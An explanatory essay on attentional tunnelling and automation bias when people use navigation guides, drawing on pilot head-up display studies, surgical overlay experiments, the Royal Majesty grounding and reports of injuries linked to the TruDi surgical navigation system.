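Tunnelling differs from inattentional blindness, which is the failure to notice a visible but unexpected object while attending to something else. In the best-known demonstration, people watching a video count how often players in white shirts pass a basketball, and about half of them fail to see a person in a gorilla suit walk through the game. They aren't necessarily tunnelling, because they have no guide and may be giving the counting exactly the attention it needs. Someone can also tunnel on a display and miss a hazard they knew might appear, which isn't inattentional blindness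 because the hazard wasn't unexpected.

Visual clutter is a simpler problem than attentional tunnelling. Lines and symbols on a display hide or crowd whatever lies behind them, which can make a screw hard to see even for someone looking for it. Automation bias is an error in what a person concludes from the machine's output. A surgeon shows this bias by glimpsing the screw but dismissing it because the system gave no warning, or by following a marker to the wrong place. A surgeon who never sees the screw because they focused on the artery's outline for too long has tunnelled.

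### Pilots and the obstacle on the runway

A head-up display projects flight information into the pilot's forward view, so the pilot can read it without looking down. In *Cognitive issues in head-up displays* (1980), Fischer, Haines and Price tested whether this helps pilots notice things outside. Eight airline pilots flew a Boeing 727 simulator through turbulence, wind shear and poor visibility, making 18 approaches with a head-up display and 13 with conventional instruments. When an obstacle unexpectedly appeared on the runway, they took an average of 4.13 seconds to respond with the display and 1.75 seconds without it. Two of the eight never saw the obstacle when they were using the display. At a typical approach speed of about 70 metres per second, an airliner travels roughly 170 metres in the extra 2.4 seconds. The pilots did fly more accurately with the display, both vertically and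 sideways.

Eight pilots are too few to give a reliable figure, but later work found a similar trade-off. Wickens and Alexander (2009), as cited in the review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024), found that augmented displays helped pilots keep to their flight path but made them more likely to miss critical, unexpected events. *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) pooled 35 flight-simulator studies, some of which used a "highway in the sky", a computer-drawn corridor that shows the pilot where to fly. Pilots missed 55% of truly surprising events outside the window with the highway and 26% without it.

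Expectation also mattered. Across the pooled studies, pilots missed 50% of outside events that were truly surprising, such as one on the last landing of an otherwise uneventful session. They missed only 23% of unexpected events that followed an earlier, different failure, apparently because the first surprise had put them on guard. These comparisons are between studies that differed in many ways, although the researchers checked for major confounds, such as novices having flown with the highway and experts without it.

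Wickens and his colleagues also tried to predict these miss rates with a model of where people look. The simulated eye looks more often at places that are conspicuous, that change frequently, or where changes matter to the task, and less often at places that take effort to look at. A highway display changes constantly and matters for flying, so the simulated eye keeps returning to it and rarely looks at a runway where nothing has ever happened. The model makes two glances per second and counts an event as missed if no glance lands on it within 7.5 seconds. Its predicted miss rates correlated at 0.72 with the real ones, but this is fairly weak support because it covers only six conditions.

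The model shows how someone can have good reasons for where they look at each moment and still leave a dangerous place unwatched. But it can't easily explain the 1980 result, because the runway lies directly behind the symbols on a head-up display. The pilots who missed the obstacle were probably looking more or less straight at it.

### Arrows, nuclear devices and clutter

The effects of an arrow pointing at a target are easier to isolate than those of a highway in the sky, which changes many things about flying at once. In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) had eight military and eight civilian participants search computer-drawn hills for tanks, soldiers and land mines. A simulated helmet display showed an arrow towards every tank but never towards a soldier. Two of the 20 targets in each block were nuclear devices,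 which always appeared near a tank or a soldier. Participants had instructions to report these devices ahead of anything else, and the researchers had adjusted the contrast to make them stand out more than the other targets. Participants found 72% of the devices near a soldier but only 53% of those near a tank.

The arrow was accurate, and it greatly shortened the search for land mines, which it marked half the time, without making participants less accurate. These shorter searches may also explain some of the missed devices. The screen went dark as soon as a participant had dealt with a target, so someone whom the arrow led quickly to a tank had less time to come across the device. Consistent with this, participants who found a device near a tank found it sooner than those who found one near a soldier. Some of the drop from 72% to 53% may therefore reflect shorter searches rather than narrower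 attention. In surgery, a guide that lets the surgeon finish sooner could likewise leave less time to notice anything else.

Arrows and outlines also add clutter, and *Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness* (Nicoll, 2024), a Flinders University thesis, tried to separate the effect of clutter from that of tunnelling. Participants played a video game in which they watched a scene and clicked on any threat they saw. Some had cues that reliably marked the common threats, some had cues that gave no useful information, and some had no cues. A rare kind of threat never had a cue. If clutter were the whole problem, the useless cues should do as much harm as the useful ones.

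When the rare threat appeared repeatedly, informative cues improved performance on the common threats, and the predicted drop in performance on the rare one was only a trend. In the second experiment, each person saw the rare threat just once, and people with either kind of cue missed it more often than people with none, though the two cued groups showed different patterns of attention. The third experiment moved the game into virtual reality. Informative cues gave much the same results as before, but people with useless cues performed more like people with no cues. Nicoll concludes that informative cues cause tunnelling, and that useless ones add clutter, which does harm only in some settings. The claim about informative cues is better supported, since the effect of useless cues appeared in one experiment and largely vanished in the next.

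Van der Burg, Ledegang and colleagues (2024), in *Attentional Tunneling in Pilots During a Visual Tracking Task*, tested the effects of a tracking task and of visual clutter separately. Eighteen military pilots in a simulator kept their wings level by watching a horizon line, while turning their heads to keep a moving cross inside a circle on a simulated helmet display. They rolled the aircraft the wrong way an average of 2.8 times without the circle, 3.9 times with a circle 30 degrees wide, and 4.9 times with one 1.5 degrees wide. The wide circle took so little effort that pilots kept the cross inside it almost all the time, but it still made their flying worse. Adding about 54 distracting marks to the view made no significant difference.

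This is decent evidence that an engaging task can do harm where clutter doesn't. It is less clear whether it shows tunnelling in the strict sense, because the pilots had instructions to give both tasks equal priority, and people who do two things at once usually do each somewhat worse.

### The severed optic nerve

The best-known surgical experiment is *Surgeons blinded by enhanced navigation*, by Dixon, Daly and colleagues (2013). They analysed results from 32 ear, nose and throat surgeons and trainees who steered an endoscope, a thin camera, to a target point inside a cadaver's head. Seventeen had only the ordinary camera view. The other 15 saw the same view with outlines of hidden structures, such as the carotid arteries and optic nerves, drawn over it. The area near the target contained a screw and a severed optic nerve that hung into the sinus, and nobody had told the participants about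 either.

The overlay made participants more accurate, reducing their median distance from the target from 4.13 mm to 2.10 mm. But none of the 15 who had the overlay noticed the severed nerve, and only one noticed the screw. Of the 17 with the ordinary view, seven noticed the nerve, seven noticed the screw, and 12 noticed at least one of the two.

The groups are small, but the difference between them is too large to attribute to chance. If the overlay had no effect, the probability that all seven people who noticed the nerve would be in the group without it is about 1 in 170. The exact rates are less certain because they depend on how the question is asked. Participants answered four questions, starting with whether they had noticed anything unusual and ending with whether they had noticed a screw. Only four of the 32 reported anything unusual when asked the general question. The others counted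 as noticing said so only after more specific questions, which may have jogged their memories or led a few to say yes out of embarrassment. Both groups answered the same questions, though, so this is unlikely to explain the gap.

The experiment has other limits, some of which Dixon's team acknowledged. They didn't track the surgeons' eyes, so they couldn't tell whether the surgeons had looked at the nerve without registering it or had never looked at it. They used a single specimen, and the result might depend on where the objects lay relative to the target and the outlines. The surgeons were also new to the overlay. Its novelty may have drawn their attention, in which case the effect might fade with practice. Because their only task was to reach a target, they had less reason to look around than a surgeon responsible for a living patient. In a real operation, a surgeon using an overlay would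 probably notice a severed optic nerve at least some of the time.

The overlay may still be worth using, depending on how often there is something unmarked to notice. Suppose that a serious unmarked problem is visible in one operation out of 200, and that an overlay lowers the chance of noticing it from 41% to zero. The overlay would then cause one extra miss in about every 490 operations. If halving the targeting error prevented equally serious injuries more often than that, patients would be better off with the overlay. Nobody can do this calculation properly yet, because the experiments measure how often people miss things that researchers have planted, but not how often such things occur in real operations.

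### Does the overlay do the harm, or the guidance?

Two further experiments that Hults and colleagues review suggest that moving the guidance from the live view to a separate screen may not be enough to prevent attentional tunnelling. In 2014, Dixon's team repeated their experiment with 50 ear, nose and throat surgeons and residents, half of whom saw the guidance as an overlay and half on a second monitor. In 2015, Marcus and colleagues asked 50 medical students and junior doctors to find an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, inside a model head that also contained a surgical clip. Ten had no guidance, ten had conventional navigation images on a separate screen, and 30 had one of three kinds of overlay.

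A third experiment, by Hughes-Hallett and colleagues (2015), tested whether the overlaid drawings themselves make people miss things. Seventy-three surgeons and residents watched a video of an operation with no overlay, a wireframe overlay or a solid one. A swab was visible at the edge of the picture and a suture in the centre. The table shows how many people noticed each object, with the overlay styles combined.

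| Experiment | Unexpected object | No guidance | Separate screen | Overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon 2013 | Screw | 7 of 17 | – | 1 of 15 |
| Dixon 2013 | Severed nerve | 7 of 17 | – | 0 of 15 |
| Dixon 2014 | Screw | – | 15 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Dixon 2014 | Severed nerve | – | 0 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Marcus 2015 | Surgical clip | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 10 of 30 |
| Hughes-Hallett 2015 | Swab | 7 of 24 | – | 12 of 49 |
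| Hughes-Hallett 2015 | Suture | 22 of 24 | – | 44 of 49 |

In the 2014 experiment, more people noticed the screw with the separate screen, but a gap of that size or larger would arise by chance about one time in eleven. Almost nobody noticed the nerve with either display, possibly because it was less conspicuous than in the first experiment. In the experiment by Marcus and colleagues, people with a separate screen did about as badly as people with an overlay, and both did much worse than people with no guidance. Groups of ten can't support fine distinctions. Still, it looks as though following guidance can absorb attention wherever the guidance appears. (All the guided groups also finished faster, so the worry about shorter searches applies here too.)

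Hughes-Hallett and colleagues found no real difference between the overlay groups: 5 of 25 people noticed the swab with the solid overlay and 7 of 24 with the wireframe. Mental load did matter. Only 3 of the 39 participants who had to count the movements of two instruments noticed the swab, compared with 16 of the 34 who simply watched. The extra load narrowed what people noticed but did not make them worse at seeing everything, since about 90% noticed the suture in the centre whether they were counting or not.

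Hughes-Hallett's team used this to reinterpret Dixon's result. They suggested that Dixon's participants might have missed things because of the extra work of keeping the tracked probe and reference frame in the camera's line of sight whenever they used guidance. That could well be part of the explanation. But the team's own experiment is a poor test of whether overlays cause tunnelling, because its participants were watching someone else operate rather than steering by the overlay. The drawing had no bearing on their task, so for them it was at most clutter. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that moderate clutter is harmless, but it doesn't show what happens when a surgeon relies on the lines to decide where to go next.

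*Perfect registration leads to imperfect performance* (2019), a trial at Imperial College London, tested surgeons operating with an overlay that had no registration error. Eliminating that error is impossible in a real patient but easy in a simulator, where the computer has the exact position of every structure. Thirty-six experienced surgeons first removed a simulated gallbladder without guidance. They then did three more of these operations with the perfect overlay, with unaligned images beside the live view, or with no guidance.

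Both kinds of guidance reduced perforations and serious complications, but the side-by-side images reduced them more than the perfect overlay did. Surgeons with the overlay took longer to dissect the area around the cystic duct than either of the other groups, and they found the overlay more distracting than the side-by-side images. Bad alignment can't explain these differences. Tunnelling might, but so might clutter or the effort of working through a busier picture, and the trial's reported results don't include a test of whether surgeons noticed anything unexpected. Matching a separate image to the patient may also make surgeons study the anatomy more closely.

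### Why the cause of a miss matters

Hults and colleagues doubt that much of the medical research shows inattentional blindness. They set three requirements for a proper test. The object must be entirely unexpected, people must be able to do their main task without detecting it, and researchers must measure noticing directly, for example by asking. All 14 medical papers they reviewed had at least one weakness on these points or in how they reported their results. Many used several "unexpected" objects. Someone who has spotted one, such as a screw, may start looking for other oddities, so the next object no longer counts as unexpected.

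This objection applies to Dixon's 2013 experiment, but it has little effect on the main result. The first object a person notices is still unexpected, so the number of people who noticed at least one object is a fair measure. Without the overlay, 12 of 17 did so, compared with 1 of 15 with it. Using two objects gives people two chances to notice something, which inflates the rates in both groups. The counts also imply that just two of the 17 people with the ordinary view noticed both objects, when about three would be expected if noticing one had no effect on noticing the other. So there is no sign that spotting the first object sent people looking for the second. The experiment by Marcus and colleagues avoids the problem because it used only one object, though they didn't explain exactly how they decided whether someone had noticed the clip.

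By the same standard, the participants who missed nuclear devices weren't inattentionally blind, because they knew such devices might appear. Nicoll's rare threat is a borderline case, since players were told to click on any threat. Their misses count as failures of divided attention because people were trying to watch for two things and managed only one.

How to prevent a miss depends on whether the surgeon divided their attention badly or didn't expect the object. Hults and colleagues point out that tests of attention and working memory predict how well people deliberately divide their attention. A meta-analysis of 74 samples found that such tests predict almost nothing about who will notice an unexpected object. If surgeons miss things because they divide their attention badly, hospitals might be able to select or train people who do it better. If the objects are truly unexpected, selection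 is unlikely to help, and Hults and colleagues suggest a second reviewer with different expectations or a different task.

Telling people what to look for can have a large effect on whether they notice something visible. The review describes a study of MRI scans from 60 patients with known brain lesions. Neuroradiologists doing routine readings missed the lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 patients.

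### Does expertise protect against missing the unexpected?

In an experiment by Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules, and the last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of a typical nodule. Twenty of the 24 missed it, although eye tracking showed that more than half of them had looked directly at it. This is a problem for any model that equates looking with noticing, including the one Wickens's team used for pilots. None of the 25 people without medical training noticed the gorilla, so the experiment is at most weak evidence that expertise helps.

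Larger studies give little reason for optimism. De Cassai and colleagues hid a gorilla's head in a chest X-ray and showed it to 699 anaesthetists and residents. Only 34 reported it. The rate was 5.4% among those with up to five years of experience and 2.7% among those with 16 or more. The lower rate represents only two people out of 74, so it doesn't show that experience makes detection worse, but it doesn't suggest that experience helps either. A gorilla is an odd test of medical skill, but the results were only somewhat better with real disease. When 50 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules, 33 failed to report a large breast mass and 15 failed to report swollen lymph nodes. Neither years of experience nor the number of scans they read each week predicted who would notice.

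Experts can even notice less than beginners. Ho and colleagues showed medical students and qualified anaesthetists a video of a simulated operation and asked them to report anything abnormal. The patient's head moved, and 38 of the 46 students noticed, compared with 13 of the 31 anaesthetists. One plausible reason is that the anaesthetists knew which signs usually matter, such as heart rate and breathing, and filtered out the rest, while the students didn't yet know what they could safely ignore.

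Experience helped more in a study of police officers. During a simulated traffic stop, about 58% of trainees failed to notice a gun in plain view on the car's dashboard, compared with a third of experienced officers. Years of traffic stops teach officers to watch for guns. In a study of a simulated cardiac arrest, 70% of experts failed to notice that the patient's oxygen supply had come loose, compared with 80% of people with little or no training. That difference is small enough to be due to chance.

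These results suggest that expertise changes what people expect and therefore what they look for. It may not improve their ability to notice things they have no reason to expect. If so, an experienced surgeon using an overlay should be better than a trainee at spotting a common complication but no better at spotting a stray screw. Dixon's experiments are consistent with this but can't confirm it. They found no difference between surgeons and trainees, but the groups were too small to reveal any but a very large difference.

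## Automation bias: following a guide that is wrong

Suppose the registration has slipped, and the display shows a surgeon's drill 4 mm clear of a nerve it is about to touch. The surgeon sees that the bone looks wrong but trusts the display and keeps drilling. This is automation bias, which means acting on a machine's output, or failing to act because the machine gives no warning, instead of weighing the other available evidence. Drilling on because the display wrongly shows a safe distance is an error of commission. Ignoring the odd-looking bone because a distance alarm hasn't sounded is an error of omission.

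People often suspect automation bias when someone using a guide has an accident, but it is hard to demonstrate. Three things have to be true:

1. The guide was wrong.
2. The person had evidence against it at the time, or could easily have got some.
3. The person would have done better without the guide.

If the guide was right, it didn't mislead the person, though they may have missed something through inattention, like the surgeons who overlooked a severed optic nerve. If nothing within reach contradicted the guide, the person couldn't have caught the error even with perfect judgement. People also make serious mistakes without any guide. Suppose 30 out of 100 surgeons damage a nerve when the display is 3 mm off, and 25 out of 100 do so with no display. The bad guidance then accounts for only about five of the 30 injuries, and the difficulty of the operation accounts for the rest.

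Someone can meet all three conditions and still have acted sensibly, because it is often reasonable to defer to a guide that is usually more accurate than one's own eyes. So the strength of the contrary evidence also matters, as does how easily the person could have followed it up.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On the evening of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran onto a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people on board. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The officers thought they were about 17 miles away, in the shipping lanes leading to Boston. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), gives an unusually full record of what the officers could see.

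The ship's GPS receiver calculated the ship's position from satellite signals and passed it to an autopilot, which steered along a programmed track and corrected for wind and current. About an hour after the ship left Bermuda, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed, without accounting for wind or current. For the next 33 hours, the wind and sea pushed the ship to the west-southwest, while the map on the radar screen still showed it on its track. The error grew by only about half a mile an hour, so no single position would have looked odd next to the one before.

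The officers had several chances to notice:

| When | Evidence against the displayed position | What the officers did |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout the voyage | The GPS receiver showed the letters "SOL" and "DR", meaning that it had no satellite position and was using dead reckoning | Read positions from the same screen without noticing the letters |
| Throughout the voyage | Loran-C, a separate system using radio stations on land, gave another position | Did not compare the two systems properly |
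| About 8.30 pm | Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights | The second officer acknowledged the reports and took no action |
| Before 9.45 pm | The second buoy marking the lanes did not appear, by eye or on radar | The second officer told the captain that he had seen it |
| Shortly after 10.10 pm | A lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead | The second officer acknowledged the report and took no action |

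The ship ran aground at 10.25 pm. The red lights were on Nantucket, whose radio towers are about 30 miles from the lanes and not normally visible from there.

Not all of these failures are automation bias. When the receiver lost the satellites, it chirped for one second in a chart room behind the main console, where the officers probably couldn't hear it. The letters then stayed on its small screen. The officers knew what the letters meant and looked at that screen whenever they plotted the ship's hourly position, but they all testified that they hadn't seen the letters. This seems to be a failure of attention, since nobody saw the letters and chose to disregard them.

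Some evidence may also never have reached the officers. Fishermen on two vessels saw a cruise ship where cruise ships rarely went, and at about 8.42 pm one of them tried to call it by radio. The NTSB couldn't confirm whether the second officer heard the call. The fishermen discussed the ship's wrong position among themselves in Portuguese, and their English call to the ship conveyed no urgency.

### Checks that used the GPS twice

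Much of the checking on the bridge wasn't independent. The captain required the officers to plot the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver. The chart and the electronic map were therefore bound to agree.

An alarm was supposed to sound if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own dead reckoning. But once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, with the same compass and speed log, both positions had practically the same error, so the alarm did not sound.

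Earlier GPS faults had set off this alarm, so the officers had some reason to find its silence reassuring. The NTSB compares this to a problem Wiener and Curry described in 1980, in which people stop consulting the primary source of information and wait for the backup warning instead. Its example is a 1987 Northwest Airlines crash in Michigan. The crew tried to take off with the aircraft in the wrong configuration, apparently having relied on a warning system instead of checking the flaps and slats themselves. Both cases involve errors of omission, though the Royal Majesty's officers may not have known that their alarm couldn't detect this kind of fault.

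The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot did not read the mark. Raytheon, which made the receiver, assumed that other equipment would. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, had not programmed it to do so because its designers expected a failed GPS to send blank or unchanging positions.

The captain did ask whether the officers had seen the buoys at the edge of the lanes, which was a good check because a buoy's position doesn't depend on the ship's GPS. At about 6.45 pm, the chief officer found a radar target at roughly the time, bearing and distance at which he expected the first buoy, and it matched the buoy's place on the map. He couldn't confirm it by eye because of glare from the setting sun. The target was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 17 miles west of the lanes.

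The chief officer was unlucky, because a radar target in exactly the right place would normally be good evidence that the ship was on track. An apparently independent observation therefore supported the guide. But when he told the captain that the ship had passed the buoy, he did not mention that he had never seen it, and he did not tell the second officer who took over at 8 pm either.

The second officer's actions are harder to excuse. When the captain asked about the next buoy, the officer said he had seen it. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track", and that perhaps the radar hadn't reflected the buoy. The captain was therefore given the GPS position again, reported as a sighting. He compared it with the map, saw that they agreed, and left the bridge at about 10.10 pm.

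### How strong was the evidence against the map?

Each warning had a possible innocent explanation. GPS had worked well on the ship for three and a half years, and radar doesn't always pick up a buoy. An officer who considered the warnings one at a time might reasonably have thought each was more likely a fluke than a sign of a serious GPS error.

But the warnings were much stronger in combination. Suppose, with invented numbers, that GPS is badly wrong on one voyage in 1,000. An officer who is on track fails to find a given buoy one time in 20, while one who is far off track always fails to find it. Missing the buoy then raises the probability of being off track from 0.1% to about 2%. If unexpected red lights are also 50 times as likely when the ship is off track, seeing them raises the probability to about 50%. (This assumes that the two warnings are independent for a ship on track. If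 fog or careless watching could explain both, they would count for less.)

Even a 2% chance of being lost near a shoal would have justified a check, and the second officer could have made one quickly. He could have gone to the chart room and read the Loran-C receiver, which showed the correct position when the captain had it checked after the grounding. Or he could have changed the radar's range from 6 miles to 12, which the NTSB found would have revealed Nantucket.

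This is about as clear a case of automation bias as an accident can provide. The guide was badly wrong, and the second officer had contrary evidence that he could have checked in a minute or two. Officers without GPS who relied on Loran-C would have known roughly where they were as they approached the coast, and would very probably have done better.

Other failures contributed. The depth alarm was set to 0 metres, the setting for port, instead of the usual 3 metres. At 3 metres, it might have warned the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. The NTSB concluded that the officers were "for all intents and purposes, sailing the map display", but it also blamed poor training by the cruise line and the design of the bridge equipment.

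Ships now also face deliberate interference with satellite positioning, including jamming, which drowns out the signals, and spoofing, which imitates them. The day before the MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea in May 2025, a UK monitoring service said ships in the area had reported disruption lasting several hours, according to gCaptain, a shipping news site. The maritime data company Windward found that false jumps in ships' positions averaged 6,300 km in the first quarter of that year. An officer is far more likely to notice a jump of thousands of kilometres than a drift of half a mile an hour, so an accident during interference isn't necessarily a case of automation bias. To tell whether it was, investigators would have to establish what the crew saw and when, as they did for the Royal Majesty.

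### Experiments with wrong guidance

In an experiment, unlike in an accident, a researcher can make the guide wrong on purpose, ensure that contradictory evidence is visible, and compare people who use the guide with a group who work without it.

In *Effects of Incorrect Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-Making in Mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied specialists who read breast X-rays for signs of cancer. Some used software that marked suspicious places, and others read the same images without it. The researchers deliberately included many cancers that the software had failed to mark. Readers with the software detected fewer of these cancers than readers without it.

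This meets all three conditions. The software wrongly left the cancers unmarked, the contrary evidence was in the X-ray, and the readers without software did better. The readers made errors of omission because they seem to have treated the absence of a mark as reassurance. The result doesn't show that the software does more harm than good overall, because a set of images with so many software mistakes is a poor guide to how readers perform on an ordinary day's images.

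A well-known experiment with a robot is more dramatic but harder to interpret. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues had a robot guide 26 participants to a meeting room, guiding half of them badly. The researchers then staged a fire emergency with smoke and an alarm, and all 26 followed the robot when it pointed towards an exit other than the door they had come in by.

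The robot's earlier mistakes gave some participants a reason to doubt it, but the exit it indicated may have been as good as the one they knew, so it isn't clear that the robot was wrong. A small follow-up study gives better evidence of people following bad guidance. The robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most participants still didn't leave the way they had come in. However, without a comparison group that had no robot, we can't tell how many would have left promptly on their own. Participants may also have suspected that the emergency was staged, in which case following the robot was a fairly harmless way to see what happened.

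In *Display Signaling in Augmented Reality*, Yeh and Wickens (2001) extended their earlier research on cues that point towards military targets by varying how reliable the cues were. Cues helped people find the targets they expected and drew attention away from unexpected ones, but both effects were smaller when the cues were less reliable. This suggests that people can adjust their reliance on a guide when they know or discover that it makes mistakes. A surgeon whose navigation system has worked for years, and who rarely learns the true error at the target, has much less opportunity to adjust.

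None of these participants was operating on a patient. To test automation bias in surgery, researchers could shift the registration by a known amount on a model head and compare three groups of surgeons: one with accurate guidance, one with shifted guidance and one with none. They would have to choose the shift carefully, because surgeons can't be expected to notice 1 mm, and 20 mm might be so obvious that nobody would follow the guidance. They could also record whether each surgeon looked at the contrary evidence, because never looking at a displaced landmark is a different mistake from looking at it and trusting the screen anyway.

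The number of surgeons also matters. If shifted guidance raised the rate of nerve damage from 25% to 60%, about 30 surgeons per group would usually be enough to detect the effect. Detecting a rise from 25% to 30%, as in the example at the start of this section, would take about 1,250 per group. A small experiment that found no automation bias would therefore rule out only a large effect.

### What surgeons report about themselves

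It is much easier to ask surgeons what they would do. *Automation in Surgery* (Bahner-Heyne, Roettger and colleagues, 2009) reports a survey of 213 surgeons from 94 German hospitals who had experience with navigation systems. In the same year, Manzey, Röttger and colleagues published *Image-guided navigation*, a journal article on surgeons' views of these systems.

The surgeons in the survey generally trusted the technology. They rated it as reliable and said it improved their situation awareness (their grasp of where things were, what was happening and what would happen next). About 81% said they tested the system repeatedly during longer operations, and 97% said they tested it before particularly critical steps.

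A minority gave more worrying answers:

- 42 surgeons (19.6%) said that they made no further checks after the initial calibration.
- Seven (3.2%) apparently did not check even before a critical step.
- Ten (4.7%) doubted that they would quickly notice a malfunction.
- 15 (7%) said that they would probably or definitely follow the system if it conflicted with their own assessment.

The 20% figure concerns how often surgeons check the system, so it reflects complacency rather than automation bias, even though it sounds the most alarming. A surgeon who never rechecks the system has not necessarily followed it into an error. Not rechecking still seems unwise in long operations, because Stieglitz and colleagues found that navigation could lose considerable accuracy over several hours.

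The 7% figure is closer to automation bias, but it doesn't meet the test either. The question was hypothetical, so there was no wrong guide and no evidence against it. Some of the 15 surgeons may have been thinking of cases where they couldn't see the anatomy well and the system had just passed a landmark check, and following it would then be sensible. Surgeons also answered on a five-point agreement scale, which gave them no obvious way to say that they would stop and touch a landmark.

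The figure is also imprecise. Even if the 213 surgeons were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 11%, and they weren't. The researchers sent the head of each of 292 hospitals five questionnaires to distribute. They give a response rate of 38.4%, but this counts hospitals, including 18 that replied only to say that they didn't use navigation. The 213 surgeons represent about 15% of the 1,460 questionnaires sent out. Hospital heads may have passed the questionnaires to their keenest users, and surgeons who take safety seriously may have been more willing to answer.

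People don't always know, or accurately report, how they check machines. The chief officer of the Royal Majesty testified that he had compared GPS with Loran-C at 5 pm and 6 pm on the day of the accident, and that Loran-C put the ship about a mile southeast of its GPS position. If the drift was steady, the ship was by then 14 or 15 miles west-southwest of its GPS position. The NTSB found no evidence that the Loran-C receiver was faulty and concluded that the officers weren't deliberately comparing the two systems. The chief officer may have misread the receiver or misremembered, but a survey might well have counted him as someone who checks.

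For similar reasons, the surgeons' confidence that they would notice a malfunction isn't very reassuring. Faults such as a knocked reference frame don't show on the display, and surgeons who had missed most of them would know of only a few. The ten who doubted they would notice a malfunction may have understood the system better than their colleagues. The reported gain in situation awareness has the same weakness, because a wrong display can make a surgeon feel just as well informed as a correct one.

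Surgeons said that navigation reduced effort and frustration but increased mental demands and time pressure. This may also help explain why people skip checks, because a one-minute check is a greater burden when the system has made the operation feel rushed.

Bahner-Heyne and colleagues acknowledge that questionnaire answers are only a first screening for problems. They also note that the systems in the survey only provided information, so the results may not apply to navigated control, which takes over some of the surgeon's decisions and actions. The survey still shows that some surgeons endorse following the system against their own assessment. If 7% of surgeons really would do so, a test with 30 surgeons would have an 11% chance of including none of them.

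### The TruDi injury reports

A more recent controversy concerns the TruDi Navigation System, which ear, nose and throat surgeons use to locate their instruments during sinus operations. In 2021 its seller, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that the software would use machine learning. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) compares problems reported to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before and after this change.

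In the roughly three years the device was on sale before the change, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one patient injury. Since then, it has received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, according to the reports. In most of these cases, the system allegedly gave surgeons the wrong location for instruments inside a patient's head. In one case, the surgeon reportedly punctured the base of the skull, and in two others the patient allegedly had a stroke after damage to a major artery.

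Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that there is "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between TruDi, its AI and the alleged injuries. It said the reports show only that surgeons were using a TruDi system when something went wrong.

The company has an interest in saying this, but it is right that the reports don't establish a cause. The FDA cautions that such reports often lack detail and can't by themselves show who or what is to blame. They can also overstate how often a device fails. Reuters describes at least 16 reports that Medtronic heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one event. Medtronic isn't an impartial judge of its own product, but the difference shows how much can depend on the investigation that follows a report.

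### Why a count of reports isn't an error rate

Reports rose from fewer than three a year (eight in about three years) to about 25 a year (100 in about four years), roughly a ninefold increase. Calculating an error rate also requires the number of operations in which surgeons used the system. If they used it in 1,000 operations a year before the change and 9,000 a year afterwards, the rate of reports per operation would be about the same.

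Changes in reporting could also raise the count. Lawsuits and publicity may encourage people to report problems they would once have ignored, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports of one incident. Other incidents may go unreported, so the true number could be higher than the count. If one in 20 problems led to a report before the change and one in five did afterwards, the count would quadruple even if the device's reliability stayed the same. The device may still have become less reliable, and the increase is large enough to justify an investigation, which would need sales or usage figures and the details of individual cases.

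Even if the failure rate did rise, the machine learning may not be responsible. According to an Acclarent post quoted by Reuters, the software identifies parts of a patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points chosen by the surgeon. Most of the alleged injuries involved errors about where the instruments were. Bad registration, a moved reference sensor or a tracking fault could cause such errors without any mistake by the AI. But if the software labelled an artery in the wrong place, a surgeon might well describe this as a location error. An update could also introduce ordinary programming faults along with the new features.

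### What the surgeon could see

Two stroke patients have sued in Texas, alleging that the AI in the TruDi system contributed to their injuries. Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. In June 2022, a surgeon operating on one of the patients, Erin Ralph, used TruDi while inflating a small balloon to widen a sinus opening. Her suit alleges that the system "misled and misdirected" him and that a carotid artery was injured, leading to a blood clot.

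According to Reuters, her lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's notes showed he was unaware of how close he was to the carotid artery. Reporters couldn't examine the notes because a court order restricts access to them. If the lawyer described them accurately, they suggest that the surgeon didn't recognise any conflict between the display and the anatomy. The camera view may have contained no useful warning, in which case this wasn't automation bias. Or he may have missed a warning, or not checked a landmark that he could have checked. A report that the system showed the wrong location isn't enough to distinguish between these possibilities.

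The reports also don't show what would have happened without the guide. Surgeons can injure the carotid artery in sinus operations without navigation, and they may choose navigation for the more difficult cases. If so, operations with navigation could have more injuries even if the system prevented some. The two operations that led to lawsuits had the same surgeon as well as the same software.

Both suits were still in progress when Reuters published its investigation in February 2026, and the courts had not settled the question. An earlier Texas ruling concerned only access to evidence. Before suing, Ralph had obtained an order requiring Acclarent to provide testimony and documents. In June 2024 an appeal court directed the trial court to withdraw that order (*In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*, Walker, 2024).

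According to Yeary (2024) on the Drug and Device Law Blog, the judges found that Ralph hadn't given enough facts to justify such an intrusion before a lawsuit. They didn't decide whether the system had caused the injury. Ralph had already questioned the surgeon and the company that monitored her nerves during the operation, and called the results "inconclusive" about the cause.

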